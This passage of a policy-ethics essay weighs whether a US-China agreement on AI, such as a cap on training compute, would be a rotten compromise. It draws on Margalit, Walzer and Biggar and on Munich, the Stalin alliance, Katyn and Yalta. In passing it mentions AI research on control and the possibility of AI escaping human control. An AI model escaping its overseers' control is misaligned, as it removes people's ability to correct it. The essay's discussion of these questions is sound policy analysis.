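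The objection that China would free ride matters much less where the United States benefits from what China takes than where it loses by China's gain. The Center for American Progress gives the example of research on keeping AI systems under control. If American developers published theirs and China published nothing, Chinese developers could still use it to make their own models safer, which would make Americans safer too. The think tank limits this to research on control and on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and wants the United States to guard the rest of its technology closely. Whether such research can be kept apart from work that makes models more capable is a technical question. If it can, China's free riding would be a poor reason to refuse the deal, even if it caused resentment.

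## How philosophers separate acceptable deals from unacceptable ones

The break-even condition measures the harm a deal does on the same scale as the catastrophe it might prevent, so a large enough catastrophe outweighs any harm, even that of helping to run prison camps. Many people think some agreements are wrong whatever they gain, and Avishai Margalit, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has tried to say which. His two Tanner Lectures at Stanford, *Indecent Compromise* and *Decent Peace* (Margalit 2005), trace this disagreement to two pictures of politics. In the economic picture, everything has a substitute and so can be exchanged, while in the religious picture some things are holy and even bargaining over them betrays them.

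Margalit thinks that both pictures influence modern politics, including secular politics. His own theory permits exchange in most cases. He argues that governments may give up a lot of justice for the sake of peace and should refuse only a small class of agreements, which he calls rotten compromises.

### What makes a compromise rotten

A compromise is rotten if it sets up or maintains a political order in which cruelty and humiliation are systematic and permanent. Cruelty here means a pattern of deliberately causing pain and distress, and humiliation means treating people as if they were not human. The people who suffer under such an order usually have no part in the negotiation.

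Margalit singles out these two evils because they deny the premise on which every moral rule depends, not because people dread them most or because they do the most damage to welfare. Morality, in his view, governs how people treat each other simply as human beings, and he calls it radical evil when a state denies that premise by treating some people as nonhuman.

His two main examples are rotten for different reasons. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a strip of Czechoslovakia where ethnic Germans lived, and Hitler promised to make no more territorial demands in Europe. Margalit considers the agreement rotten because it was made with Hitler. Nazism set out to destroy the idea that all people share a common humanity, and Margalit argues that this should already have been clear in the 1930s. He finds nothing shameful in the terms themselves. If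 Walther Rathenau, a respected statesman of Germany's democratic Weimar Republic, had asked for the same land so that three million Sudeten Germans could govern themselves, Czechoslovakia would still have lost its defences against Germany, but Rathenau would have been making a moral argument, even if a mistaken one. The motive of Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, wasn't rotten either, because he sincerely wanted peace. He was foolish to trust a man who broke his promises, but Margalit counts that as a blunder rather than a sin.

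Margalit admires the men who agreed on the US Constitution in 1787 but objects to its terms on slavery. The terms barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and required free states to return people who had escaped. The framers had an alternative, because abolition was already a "live option", meaning that a significant number of people in or close to their society had chosen it. Margalit does not blame Hammurabi, who ruled in Mesopotamia some 4,000 years ago, for keeping slaves, because nobody around him had chosen abolition.

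The Constitution did not establish slavery, so the question is whether it helped to maintain it. In the lectures, Margalit thought the union had probably undermined slavery more than it preserved it, but he judged the signers by what they could believe in good faith at the time. If the soundest judgment then available was that the union would prolong slavery, the compromise was rotten. Margalit (2009) gave a firmer verdict in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, a talk about his book of the same name, which grew out of the lectures. He said that some bad clauses are like a fly in the ointment, which spoils it a little, but that the recognition of slavery was "a cockroach in the soup", which ruined the whole dish. On this view, a government can't defend an AI treaty that contains a rotten clause by pointing to the good ones.

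### One generation, and one exception

Sometimes a government signs a bad agreement because it expects the agreement to end the cruelty sooner. Margalit accepts this defence only if the end will come within about a generation, because the victims of a longer delay could suffer for the rest of their lives. He uses "desert generation" for any generation whose lives a government sacrifices for the benefit of the next one, after the Israelites who left Egypt with Moses and died in the desert before their children reached the Promised Land. He objects to a ruler imposing hardship on people for their children's sake, but not to people choosing it themselves, as immigrants often do.

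James Madison warned in 1787 that twenty more years of slave imports would produce "all the mischief that can be apprehended". He still defended the clause allowing them, because under the old arrangement the trade could have gone on for ever. He thought the right comparison was between the slaves' prospects with the Constitution and without it. Margalit thinks this comparison is not enough. Given how long slaves lived, twenty years was already at the edge of what he allows, and the clause freed nobody. Starr adds in *Cockroaches and Compromise*, a review of Margalit's book, that the clause did not even end the trade in 1808, but only let Congress do so. Margalit said in 2009 that he could see a very strong case for the union had the framers promised abolition by 1808.

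He allows one exception to the ban. A government may sign a rotten compromise if doing so prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. The agreement is still rotten, and the government has no right to claim otherwise.

### Guilt or regret

The idea that a right decision can still leave a person guilty is much older than Margalit. The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave it its standard modern form, the problem of dirty hands, in *Political Action* (1973). He imagines a decent candidate who can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest ward boss. He also imagines a politician who takes office on a promise to end a colonial war, then has a captured rebel tortured because the rebel probably knows the location of bombs about to go off in apartment buildings. Walzer holds that ordering the torture may be the right thing to do, but that the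 politician is still guilty of a moral crime. He wants leaders who can make such a decision and recognize their guilt.

Utilitarians, who judge an act by how much good it does, reply that nobody can be guilty of doing the right thing. They may add that feelings of guilt are useful because they stop people from breaking good rules too readily. Walzer answers that a politician who believed his guilt was merely useful would stop feeling it, because he would no longer have a reason to. He also points out that people who break a rule for good reasons usually offer an excuse as well as a justification, and that by offering an excuse they admit fault.

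Nigel Biggar, a theologian at Oxford, believes in absolute moral rules, unlike utilitarians, but in *Compromise* he agrees with them that a decision which is right, all things considered, is in no way wrong. The person who made it should regret and even lament any terrible loss it involves, but has nothing to repent of. Biggar argues that if a rule forbids what is clearly the right act, the rule is too broad. He would therefore separate torture, which he calls wicked by definition, from "aggressive interrogation", which inflicts pain as a last resort to protect the innocent. He would keep both illegal but call only torture immoral.

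His example also shows the danger of his method. The prisoner suffers the same pain whichever name is used, and a government that narrows a rule whenever it has a good reason to break it can narrow it again next year. But Walzer admits that his own view has a weakness too, because a leader can send people to their deaths, suffer visibly over it, and treat that suffering as full atonement. Walzer would like society, rather than the leader, to decide what atonement is enough, though he knows how rarely that happens.

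The disagreement affects what a democracy owes after it signs an agreement with Beijing. Guilt means it owes something to the people it has wronged. Walzer mentions a suggestion by the philosopher Robert Nozick that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations. A government could make partial reparations by taking in Uyghur refugees, for instance. Regret creates no such duty, but Biggar expects a government to keep working for whatever good it has given up for the time being.

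### Supreme emergency

Walzer (1977) later argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* that a state may break the ban on attacking civilians, one of the gravest rules of war, only in a supreme emergency. The danger must be close and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the massacre or enslavement of a people. A defeat in which a country would lose some territory doesn't qualify, however near it is, and neither does a horror that is far off. Even when a danger is both near and horrifying, a state may not attack the innocent while it has other means of fighting and winning.

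Walzer's example is Britain between the summers of 1940 and 1942, when France had fallen and Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. Britain could attack Germany only with bombers, and their crews could hardly aim. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Britain could bomb whole cities or give up its air offensive. It bombed the cities, and over the course of the war killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. Walzer thinks the early raids were defensible only if Britain had no other way to prevent a Nazi victory. He refuses to put a figure on the chance of that victory and doubts that anyone could calculate it.

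### Marks of a bad deal between states

Biggar lists eight marks of a bad compromise. Two involve ordinary weighing of goods, where someone chooses less of a good over more of it or a lesser good over a greater one. A third is the absence of regret, which in a government would show in how it talked about the deal. A compromise is also bad if it breaks an absolute rule, though Biggar concedes that people disagree about which rules are absolute. The remaining marks, which he draws from history, bear most directly on bargains between governments.

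In 1902 the Peace of Vereeniging ended Britain's war with the two Boer republics in South Africa. Britain had claimed to defend the rights of black Africans against the Boers, but the treaty let the republics decide on those rights themselves once they had regained self-government. Some historians call this a betrayal. Biggar defends it because Britain feared that the war would start again, could not afford a long occupation, and hoped that immigration and British administration would in time make reform possible. He concludes that a compromise is bad if it abandons a good altogether or suspends the pursuit of it for reasons that are not weighty enough. Postponing a good for weighty reasons, while still meaning to achieve it, can be acceptable.

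Later events count against Biggar, because reform did not come and most black South Africans could not vote until 1994. He can reply that the signers should be judged by what they could reasonably expect, as Margalit also believes. But a government can easily say "we have only postponed it," and Biggar, unlike Margalit, sets no date by which postponement becomes abandonment. Biggar expects that Margalit's test would condemn the treaty and takes this as a reason to qualify the test, but it could equally be a reason to keep the test as it is. A democracy that left Xinjiang out of its AI talks with Beijing and never raised it anywhere else would have abandoned the Uyghurs, whatever its officials said about timing.

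The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which formally ended three decades of violence in Northern Ireland, let paramilitary prisoners out early. Biggar, a unionist, thinks this was acceptable because their convictions stood, they had served part of their sentences, and the authorities could send them back to prison if they broke the terms of their release. Britain had relaxed its normal procedure without giving up the principle that murder is a crime. He is much more doubtful about the secret letters Britain sent to republican fugitives, if these amounted to a promise of immunity, because they would have set justice aside for one side only. An AI bargain could raise the same issue over sanctions, such as those the United States imposed in 2020 on Chinese officials responsible for Xinjiang. Delaying new sanctions during a negotiation would resemble early release, but promising that nobody would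 ever answer for the camps there would be at least as bad as a secret amnesty.

The last sign of an unacceptable deal is that it makes a state complicit in an injustice that is certain, either for something fairly trivial or to avoid burdens it could bear. How much a state must contribute to an injustice before it is complicit is a large, separate question.

### A cap on training compute, signed with Beijing

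Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to cap the compute used to train any AI model in either country for ten years, and to let each side's inspectors visit the other's largest data centres. The treaty contains no trade concessions, no help for the police and no promise to keep quiet about Xinjiang. Would this treaty be a rotten compromise?

An AI deal with China would be rotten in the way the Munich agreement was only if China's leaders are radically evil in Margalit's sense. He developed his theory before the mass detentions in Xinjiang, and he sets a high bar for radical evil. In 2009 he said that the mullahs' rule in Iran was not an inhuman regime, though it might be becoming one. He even accepts the wartime alliance with Stalin, whose rule was monstrously cruel but, in Margalit's view, did not reject shared humanity in principle as Hitler's did. A reviewer in Commonweal doubted that this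 distinction matters so much. Is it so much worse to kill an innocent Jew as less than human than to kill an innocent bourgeois as an obstacle to the revolution? If it isn't, the identity of the signer matters less than Margalit thinks, and one has to look harder at the terms.

China's treatment of the Uyghurs since 2017 is close enough to systematic cruelty and humiliation that the terms matter a great deal. Margalit forbids agreements that maintain an inhuman regime, but not all agreements with one. He also holds that a compromise can confer legitimacy on the other side. The Commonweal reviewer pointed out that if legitimacy helps a regime survive, every treaty with it helps maintain it, so Margalit's ban would cover them all.

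The cap makes this difficulty greater. If chaos caused by AI would threaten the Party's rule, as the Center for American Progress argues, then a cap that prevents the chaos also protects the Party, but only by protecting everyone in China, including prisoners. Anyone who calls this maintaining the regime would also have to forbid democracies from helping to stop an epidemic in a country with a cruel government.

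Margalit's treatment of slavery suggests a better reading, on which the test is whether the agreement will prolong or deepen the cruelty, according to the best judgment available at the signing. The police in Xinjiang did not need today's frontier models to pick out people for detention, and a cap on the largest training runs gives them nothing new. The signing ceremony might bring the Party a little useful prestige, but it can get that from plenty of other summits. On this reading, the cap does not help maintain the regime, even though it leaves it in place.

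The answer could change if each government also promised to return engineers who had fled the other country after being accused there of breaking the cap. Beijing could then accuse any engineer who criticised it, and if he fled to the United States, Washington would have to send him back, much as free states had to return people who had escaped from slavery. This clause would be a cockroach, making the whole treaty unacceptable however good the rest of it was.

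The plain cap, then, does not need Margalit's exception. A more ambitious bargain might, for example if democracies helped the Party police computing in other countries and so strengthened its control at home. Defenders of such a bargain would say that it could prevent human extinction, but Margalit's wording doesn't clearly help them. He allows a rotten compromise only to prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation, and an engineered virus that escaped by accident would involve neither, because nobody would have intended the pain or humiliated the victims.

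The defenders can appeal to Margalit's reason for the rule. If cruelty and humiliation are special because they attack the shared humanity on which morality rests, then human extinction would destroy that foundation more thoroughly. This argument is plausible, but it changes the theory. Margalit says that his reason has nothing to do with welfare, and a catastrophe that killed everyone without degrading anyone would be bad mainly because of the lives it ended, not because it denied that the dead were human. Someone who wants to cover extinction should say openly that she is adding a second exception and how likely extinction has to be before that exception applies, since people could claim that almost any bargain lowers the risk slightly.

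Margalit discussed a similar problem in 2009, when an audience member asked about deals with nuclear-armed governments that oppress their people. He answered that such a deal may be permissible if the other side is coerced by the threat of those weapons, even if nobody states the threat, but not otherwise. He added that he had no general recipe. His answer fits AI badly. A country might build AI as a weapon and frighten its rivals into a deal, but the danger of an accident in a race comes from both governments, and neither is using it to extort anything.

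Margalit's one-generation limit also restricts the arguments the defenders can use. Some of them care about extinction mainly because of the enormous number of people who might live in future centuries, but Margalit would not let a government sacrifice people now in Xinjiang's prisons for people not yet born. The defenders have to argue instead that extinction would kill people alive today, including those prisoners.

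The defenders could instead appeal to Walzer's supreme emergency. Extinction is horrifying enough to qualify, and the disputed probability need not defeat them, since nobody could calculate the chance of a German victory in 1940 either. But the evidence is different. In 1940 the German army was in Paris, while the case for an AI catastrophe rests on tests, on accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and on arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. Well-informed people still disagree about that case.

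The timing of the danger is harder to establish, because Amodei and policymakers in Beijing are far apart on how soon AI might escape human control. If nobody can say whether a danger is one year away or thirty, it is hard to call it imminent. A defender might answer that the last chance to act has to be close, rather than the danger itself. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, others can copy it, so governments must agree beforehand. This is sensible advice about planning, but governments also use this reasoning to argue for preventive war, which Walzer rejects.

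He does not reject all prevention. In a preface to the 2006 edition of his book, he discusses the embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones that contained Saddam Hussein's Iraq after 1991. He thinks a reasonable perception of danger can justify such measures because they don't bring the unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences of war. So how near a danger must be depends on what a government plans to do about it. Capping training compute involves no attack, so supporters of a cap need to show only that the danger is reasonable to fear. A government that proposed to kill civilians in a third country to enforce the cap would have to show a supreme emergency, which it can't do while nobody knows when the danger would arrive.

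### The case against ruling out deals in advance

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results alone, will reject Margalit's approach from the start, because it forbids some bargains for the class they belong to, even when they would leave people better off than they would otherwise be. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, two American political theorists, made a moderate version of this objection in their book *The Spirit of Compromise*. Starr reports that they would generally accept a compromise that improves on the status quo, and that they find the limit of one generation arbitrary. If an agreement would close a system of camps in 35 years, and the camps would otherwise last for 60, refusing it on principle would be hard to justify to the prisoners. Gutmann and Thompson also say that Margalit's exceptions turn his absolute rule into, at most, a guide.

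Starr grants that the limit is somewhat arbitrary but defends it by its effect on negotiators. A leader who has absorbed Margalit's rule should "tremble" before signing anything that lets an inhuman government carry on, and one who asks only whether a deal beats the status quo will not. Starr also warns, from the history of American tax and health policy, that a long series of compromises can lead to a bad result even if each looked defensible when Congress made it. The same could happen with Beijing. A hotline is better than none, and adding joint safety tests may be better still. Joint enforcement could then look like one more modest improvement, although it would make democracies partners in the Party's policing.

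A consequentialist can try to account for this point by counting a bargain's effect on later bargains among its harms. But she would have to estimate that effect, and Biggar doubts that anyone can foresee the distant results of a decision or measure such different goods on one scale. If the estimates are that poor, even a consequentialist has a reason to set some limits before the talks begin, when nobody is yet eager to close the deal. Some of those limits will turn out to be wrong, and she will have to accept losing some bargains as a result.

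### The case against emergency exceptions

Absolutists make the opposite complaint, that governments allowed to do forbidden things in an emergency will claim emergencies that don't exist. Walzer shares the worry, and says that people use the word "emergency" to prepare themselves for brutality. The phrase "supreme emergency" itself has a bad history. Churchill used it in 1939, when he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's supply of iron ore. Britain laid the mines the next spring. Germany then invaded Norway, forced British troops to evacuate, and kept its ore supply, and Norway came under a fascist government.

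Other critics doubt that the exception can stay narrow. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) argues that if emergencies of the kind Walzer describes exist, every war a state can justifiably fight is one. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether a country's enemies could invoke the idea as well. Both worries apply to AI. Bessent's warning about losing the race and the Chinese security minister's warning about AI in hostile hands could each be used to argue that ordinary limits no longer hold.

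Walzer argues that a leader may sacrifice himself to uphold the moral law but may not sacrifice his country. An absolute rule can also harm people, when it forbids the only act that would save them. Biggar objects that Walzer would set aside every moral constraint to avert a disaster, but his own position faces hard cases too. He describes a British officer in wartime Italy who shot a small boy, mortally wounded and screaming, to end the boy's pain. Biggar thinks the officer did right, so he revises the rule against killing the innocent to allow such a killing. An absolutist who does this also makes exceptions, but writing them into the rule at least forces him to state them in general terms.

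It also helps to ask whom a claim of emergency would excuse from a moral rule. Churchill wanted permission to act against Norwegians. A president who cites the dangers of AI to justify a cap on training is asking to restrain American companies as well as Chinese ones. He may still exaggerate, and a cap could suit a company that is already ahead, but he is not asking to be excused from a moral rule. An official who says the race leaves no time for safety tests is asking to be excused from one, as is an official who says the danger is too great for anyone to mention the prisoners.

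## The alliance with Stalin against Hitler

Margalit condemns the Munich agreement but defends the alliance that Britain made with Stalin less than three years later, even though Stalin had by then killed far more people than Hitler. A review of Margalit's book in The New York Review of Books quotes his figures of some six million dead in the famine of 1932–33 and 700,000 in the purge of 1937–38. The alliance lasted almost four years and involved many separate decisions, some much easier to defend than others, so the case for fighting alongside Stalin doesn't automatically justify exchanging warnings about AI with Beijing.

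### An offer with no conditions

Stalin was Hitler's partner until Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. The two had divided Poland in 1939, and Stalin had sold Germany oil and grain while it fought Britain. Britain had been fighting for a year without another great power on its side, and Churchill greeted the news of the invasion with a "smile of satisfaction", according to Defense Media Network's *Churchill’s Deal With the Devil*. That evening he promised on the radio to give Russia whatever help he could, without asking for an apology or setting terms.

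Churchill's main argument in the broadcast, *The German Invasion of Russia* (Churchill, 1941), was self-defence. He said Hitler wanted to destroy Russia quickly so that he could bring his army and air force back from the east, invade Britain before winter and defeat it before American help could arrive. "The Russian danger is therefore our danger," Churchill concluded. He also distinguished the Russian people from their rulers. He spoke of soldiers guarding their homes and of ten thousand villages where people scraped a living from the soil, and promised help to "Russia and the Russian people".

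Churchill said that nobody had opposed communism more consistently for 25 years and that he would "unsay no word" he had spoken about it, according to Papers Past's *Violation of Frontiers*, a newspaper report from the next day. In private he was blunter. Asked whether he was betraying his principles as an arch anti-communist, he answered that his only purpose was to destroy Hitler, and that if Hitler invaded hell he would make "at least a favourable reference to the Devil in the House of Commons". *Partisan* critics and admirers have quoted the remark ever since, including in the essay *Winston Churchill*.

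The offer also risked little. British and American planners expected Germany to defeat the Red Army within weeks or months, so every week that it held out was a gain. L in the break-even condition was close to zero, because if Stalin had made a separate peace with Hitler, Britain would have been back where it stood on 21 June, less whatever supplies it had sent.

Writers still disagree about why Stalin was an acceptable partner when Hitler was not. Margalit argues that Stalin, however callous, kept the idea of a shared humanity. The New York Review's critic rejects this, because Lenin had already denied any moral standing to priests, richer peasants and other groups he thought history was leaving behind. On this view, Churchill chose between two radical evils and rightly helped the less dangerous one. David Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, suggests in The National that the difference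 was partly practical. In his account, nobody could do business with Hitler because he held to no principle that could restrain him, whereas Stalin's ideology constrained him somewhat. Runciman cites an American poll from January 1939 in which 83% favoured the Soviet Union over Germany in a war between the two, and he doubts that so many Americans were making a moral judgement.

The practical reading fits the decision of 1941 best, since Churchill's stated reasons were about what Hitler would do next. It also makes the precedent easier to use, because one has to show only that the Chinese Communist Party responds to its own interests and that the danger is great enough, not that the Party respects shared humanity. Showing that the danger is great enough is much harder for AI than it was for Hitler.

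### What Washington sent, and what it asked for

The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 let the American president send supplies, without immediate payment, to any country whose defence he thought vital to the United States. Roosevelt extended it to the Soviet Union on 7 November, when German troops were close to Moscow. By the end of the war the United States had shipped the Soviets some 17.5 million tons of goods worth about $11 billion, out of roughly $50 billion for all its allies. The cargoes included around 400,000 trucks and jeeps, thousands of aircraft and tanks, nearly 2,000 locomotives and more than four million tons of food.

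How much difference Allied supplies made is disputed. Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran Soviet economic planning, put them at about 4% of Soviet output, a figure that suited the Soviet government once the Cold War had begun. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that they came to about a tenth of Soviet national product in 1943 and 1944. Over 80% of the American tonnage left port in 1943 or later, so the Red Army stopped the Germans at Moscow and Stalingrad mostly with its own weapons. The supplies did more to speed its later advance, because trucks and tinned meat let the army keep moving far from its railways. The American military historians David Glantz and Jonathan House think that without Western help Stalin might have needed another 12 to 18 months to beat Germany.

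The Soviet contribution was enormous. About three-quarters of German military deaths in the war resulted from the fighting in the east. The Soviet Union lost 27 million soldiers and civilians, according to The Spectator, while American military deaths on all fronts came to about 400,000. Each extra year of war would also have given the Nazis another year to murder people in the countries they occupied. The alliance therefore achieved its purpose.

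In return the democracies asked mainly that Stalin keep fighting. In July 1941 Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to help each other and to make no separate peace. In September the Soviet government accepted the Atlantic Charter, a statement by Roosevelt and Churchill that peoples should choose their own governments, but added that its application would have to fit the "historic peculiarities" of particular countries. Roosevelt, worried about Catholic opposition to the aid, asked for a public gesture on religious freedom. A Soviet spokesman replied that the constitution already promised it.

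Neither the American nor the British government made its help conditional on Stalin closing the labour camps or restoring the independence of the Baltic states, which he had annexed in 1940. Washington did not even insist on knowing how the Red Army used the aid. General John Deane, who led the American military mission in Moscow, complained about this in late 1944. He wanted to ask for something in exchange for each new favour, and warned that the Soviets would not return past favours out of gratitude.

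Deane had a point by then, but Stalin had needed help most in 1941 and 1942, when refusing it was also most dangerous for Britain and the United States. Once his armies were winning, Washington could have bargained harder with less risk of a Soviet collapse. But Roosevelt now also wanted Stalin to join the war against Japan, which gave him a new reason not to press.

### Katyn

British diplomats obtained one humane concession from Stalin in 1941. They pressed him to reach an agreement with the Polish government in exile in London, and he agreed to free the Poles whom his police had deported or imprisoned. As the freed men gathered to form an army, thousands of officers were missing. When the Poles asked Stalin where the officers were, he suggested that they had escaped to Manchuria.

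On 13 April 1943 the Germans announced that they had found the graves of Polish officers in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk. Stalin's security police, the NKVD, had shot the officers in the spring of 1940. The Soviet leadership had ordered the killing of about 22,000 Polish prisoners at Katyn and other sites. Moscow blamed the Germans, who had captured the area in the summer of 1941. When the Polish government asked the Red Cross to investigate, Stalin broke off relations with it.

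*Maisky telegram to USSR* (1943), by the Soviet ambassador in London, Ivan Maisky, reports that Churchill thought his government had enough authority to counter the German story in Britain. He was more worried about Roosevelt, whose country had six Polish daily newspapers and many Polish voters. This is a Soviet diplomat's account, but it fits what Churchill wrote to his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, on 28 April. He said there was no use in "prowling morbidly round the three year old graves at Smolensk" (quoted in *Germans find bodies at Katyn*). If the graves were three years old, the men in them had died more than a year before German soldiers reached the forest.

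In May Owen O'Malley, the British ambassador to the Polish government in exile, concluded in a detailed report that the evidence pointed to Soviet guilt. He wrote that the British government had restrained the Poles from stating their case and discouraged the press from looking into it, and had thereby used "the good name of England like the murderers used the conifers", meaning the young trees planted over the graves. Churchill sent the report to Roosevelt, recommended that he read it and asked for it back, according to the International Churchill Society (2012).

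The best defence of the silence appears in a British telegram among the papers collected by Katyn Files. One of its main aims was "to shift argument from past to future" and to turn attention from the dead to the living. Many Poles were still in the Soviet Union, and only Stalin could let them out. An open accusation would also have pleased the Germans, who had publicised the graves to split their enemies. These were serious reasons for a government at war to stay silent for a time, but they do not justify blaming the wrong party.

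American officials not only stayed silent but also suppressed evidence of Soviet guilt. In May 1943 US military intelligence replied to an offer of information on Katyn that it was interested "only if report shows German complicity", according to a telegram quoted by the Deccan Herald. The Germans took John Van Vliet, a captured American officer, to the graves, and he sent home coded messages about what he had seen. After his release in 1945 he wrote a report that blamed the Soviets. A general in Washington classified it as top secret, and it then disappeared. In the same year George Earle, a former governor of Pennsylvania who had served as Roosevelt's envoy in the Balkans, wanted to publish his own findings. Roosevelt forbade it in writing, and the navy posted Earle to Samoa.

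Washington also had a report that supported Moscow's account. In January 1944 Soviet officials took foreign journalists to Katyn, accompanied by Kathleen Harriman, the 26-year-old daughter of the American ambassador. She concluded that the Germans had probably carried out the massacre, and her father forwarded her account in *U.S. Embassy Moscow Despatch No. 207* (1944), now held by the Wilson Center. She later told Congress that she had changed her mind. Roosevelt could therefore cite some evidence for the Soviet account, but it was a weak response to O'Malley's report because the Soviets, who were themselves suspects, had arranged the tour.

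The American and British governments continued to conceal the truth about Katyn after the military excuse for doing so ended in 1945. Soviet prosecutors charged the Germans with the massacre at Nuremberg, and neither government publicly contradicted them. The tribunal left Katyn out of its judgment. In 1952 a committee of the US House of Representatives found the Soviets guilty and criticised American officials for suppressing evidence. The Foreign Office in London declined for decades to say who was responsible. In 1973 its historical adviser wrote an internal memorandum on the British reaction, which the department did not publish until 2003 (Butler, 2003). The Soviet government admitted its guilt in 1990, and in 2012 the US National Archives released about 1,000 pages of documents that showed how much the American government had known.

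Allen Paul, who wrote a history of the Katyn massacre, told The Moscow Times (2012) that the cover-up delayed American understanding of Stalinism and that the West's refusal to listen made the Poles' fate worse. The first claim is easier to accept, because the American government hid the truth about the massacre from voters who were judging Roosevelt's policy towards Stalin. The second is less certain, because Stalin wanted a compliant government in Warsaw anyway, and public anger in London would not have kept his army out of Poland. But the silence made the Polish government in exile look like the party that had damaged the alliance.

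### From Tehran to Yalta

The three leaders first met at Tehran in November 1943. Stalin wanted to keep the eastern part of Poland that he had taken under his pact with Hitler, and Churchill proposed moving the whole country west, with German land as compensation. Roosevelt told Stalin privately that he agreed, but said he could not take part in any public decision before the 1944 election because several million Polish Americans would be voting. Neither man told the Polish government. Its prime minister, Stanisław Mikołajczyk, learned what Roosevelt had said from the Soviet foreign minister almost a year later.

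By then Stalin had shown how little he would do for Poles who did not obey him. In August 1944 the Polish underground army rose against the Germans in Warsaw, with Soviet troops nearby. The Red Army did not come to its rescue, and historians still argue over whether it could have broken through that month. But Stalin could have let Allied planes land on Soviet airfields after dropping supplies, and for weeks he refused. The Germans crushed the uprising and destroyed the city.

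That October in Moscow, Churchill wrote on a scrap of paper how Britain and the Soviet Union might share influence in the Balkans and Hungary. Stalin would have 90% in Romania and 75% in Bulgaria, Britain would have 90% in Greece, and they would divide Yugoslavia and Hungary equally. Nobody consulted the countries concerned. Cohen-Almagor (2026), in *Book Review*, recounts that Churchill called it his "naughty document" and thought its crudeness would shock the Americans. Stalin largely kept his word on Greece, where he let Britain prevail in a civil conflict.

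When the leaders met again at Yalta, in Crimea, in February 1945, the Red Army held Poland and had come within 50 miles of Berlin. They fixed Poland's eastern frontier roughly along the Curzon Line, which British diplomats had proposed in 1920, and Poland lost almost half its pre-war territory. *Appeasement at Yalta*, a hostile account, says this ratified Stalin's hold on "the spoils of his pact with Hitler". The leaders agreed that Stalin's communist government in Warsaw would stay in place but take in other Polish leaders and hold "free and unfettered elections" as soon as possible. A separate declaration promised democratic governments across liberated Europe.

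The agreement set no date for the Polish elections and provided no inspectors. Roosevelt's chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, told him the wording was so elastic that the Russians could stretch it from Yalta to Washington without technically breaking it. Roosevelt agreed and said it was the best he could do for Poland at the time. Within weeks the Soviet police had invited sixteen leaders of the Polish underground to talks and arrested them. The communists held the elections in January 1947 and rigged them.

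Roosevelt did secure Stalin's promises to enter the war against Japan and join the United Nations, and Stalin kept both. But Roosevelt weakened his own position by seeing himself as an arbiter between Churchill and Stalin. Time's *The Yalta Story* reports that his adviser Harry Hopkins wrote to him in a note during the talks that the Russians had "given in so much" that the Americans should not let them down, and that the British could disagree if they wanted to. Churchill held back some of his objections for fear of driving Roosevelt to Stalin's side. Democracies that negotiate with Beijing separately could find themselves in a similar position.

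### Did Yalta lend Stalin legitimacy?

Margalit calls the Yalta agreement rotten because it accepted Stalin's "systematically cruel and humiliating rule" over Eastern Europe. He also condemns the resulting forced repatriation of Soviet citizens. He knows the text promised free governments, but he thinks Western signatures made conquest look like an agreed settlement. In his 2009 talk, Margalit pointed out that recognising an enemy as a legitimate partner can be the biggest concession in a negotiation, and that the side granting it usually expects a major concession in return. On Poland, Stalin gave only a promise that nobody could enforce.

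The usual defence of Yalta is that the Red Army already occupied Eastern Europe. The American Prospect accepts that Roosevelt lent American legitimacy to the Soviet-backed states, but argues that the occupation had settled their political future whatever he or Churchill thought. The historian Simon Sebag Montefiore told Laurence Rees that Yalta was a "moral betrayal" and also that "there simply was no choice". Churchill did look for an alternative days after Germany surrendered, when he asked his military chiefs whether British and American troops, with help from German soldiers, could drive the Soviets back and win a fair deal for Poland. They concluded that the plan, codenamed Operation Unthinkable, was not feasible.

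Biggar concludes that acquiescing in someone else's cruelty is not a bad compromise if one is powerless to stop it. This is a good answer to the charge that Roosevelt gave Poland away, since he did not control it. But it does not fully answer Margalit, because being unable to remove an occupier does not oblige anyone to sign an agreement about the occupied country. American policy on the Baltic states shows that there was an alternative. The United States refused to recognise their annexation in 1940 and maintained that position, even during the alliance, until they regained independence in 1991. The refusal freed nobody at the time, but it did not stop the United States from fighting alongside Stalin.

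Poland was a harder case, because Roosevelt and Churchill hoped to get some non-communists into its government and could not do that without negotiating. Stalin's public promise of elections also gave them grounds to accuse him when he broke it. Western policy was weaker afterwards. In July 1945 Churchill and Harry Truman, who had become president when Roosevelt died in April, recognised the reorganised government in Warsaw and dropped the one in London, although Stalin had already put the sixteen underground leaders on trial. Recognition was the one thing Stalin still wanted from them in Poland, and they could have withheld it until the election, though that would probably not have changed who ruled the country.

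RealClearHistory's *Bargain with the Devil at Yalta* (2012) quotes the Harvard historian Serhii Plokhy, who draws the lesson from Yalta that democracies should be "prepared to pay a price" for close involvement with governments that do not share their values. The warning is fair, but in 1945 most of the harm fell on the Poles, whose frontier Roosevelt and Churchill had settled without them.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

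Churchill accepted Stalin as a partner because the threat from Hitler was obvious. In June 1941 Hitler's army was inside the Soviet Union, and his bombers had been attacking British cities for months. The danger from advanced AI is still disputed, which counts against an AI bargain, at least one that requires serious moral compromises.

A visible enemy also made it easier to rely on Stalin. He had to fight because the Germans were trying to destroy his state, and Churchill could tell he was fighting from where the German divisions were. A government that promised to stop training a dangerous model could continue in secret, believing that this made it safer, so an AI bargain needs checks that the wartime alliance could mostly do without. A less certain danger can justify joining a warning line, however, because the government would share only information, whereas Churchill was offering weapons.

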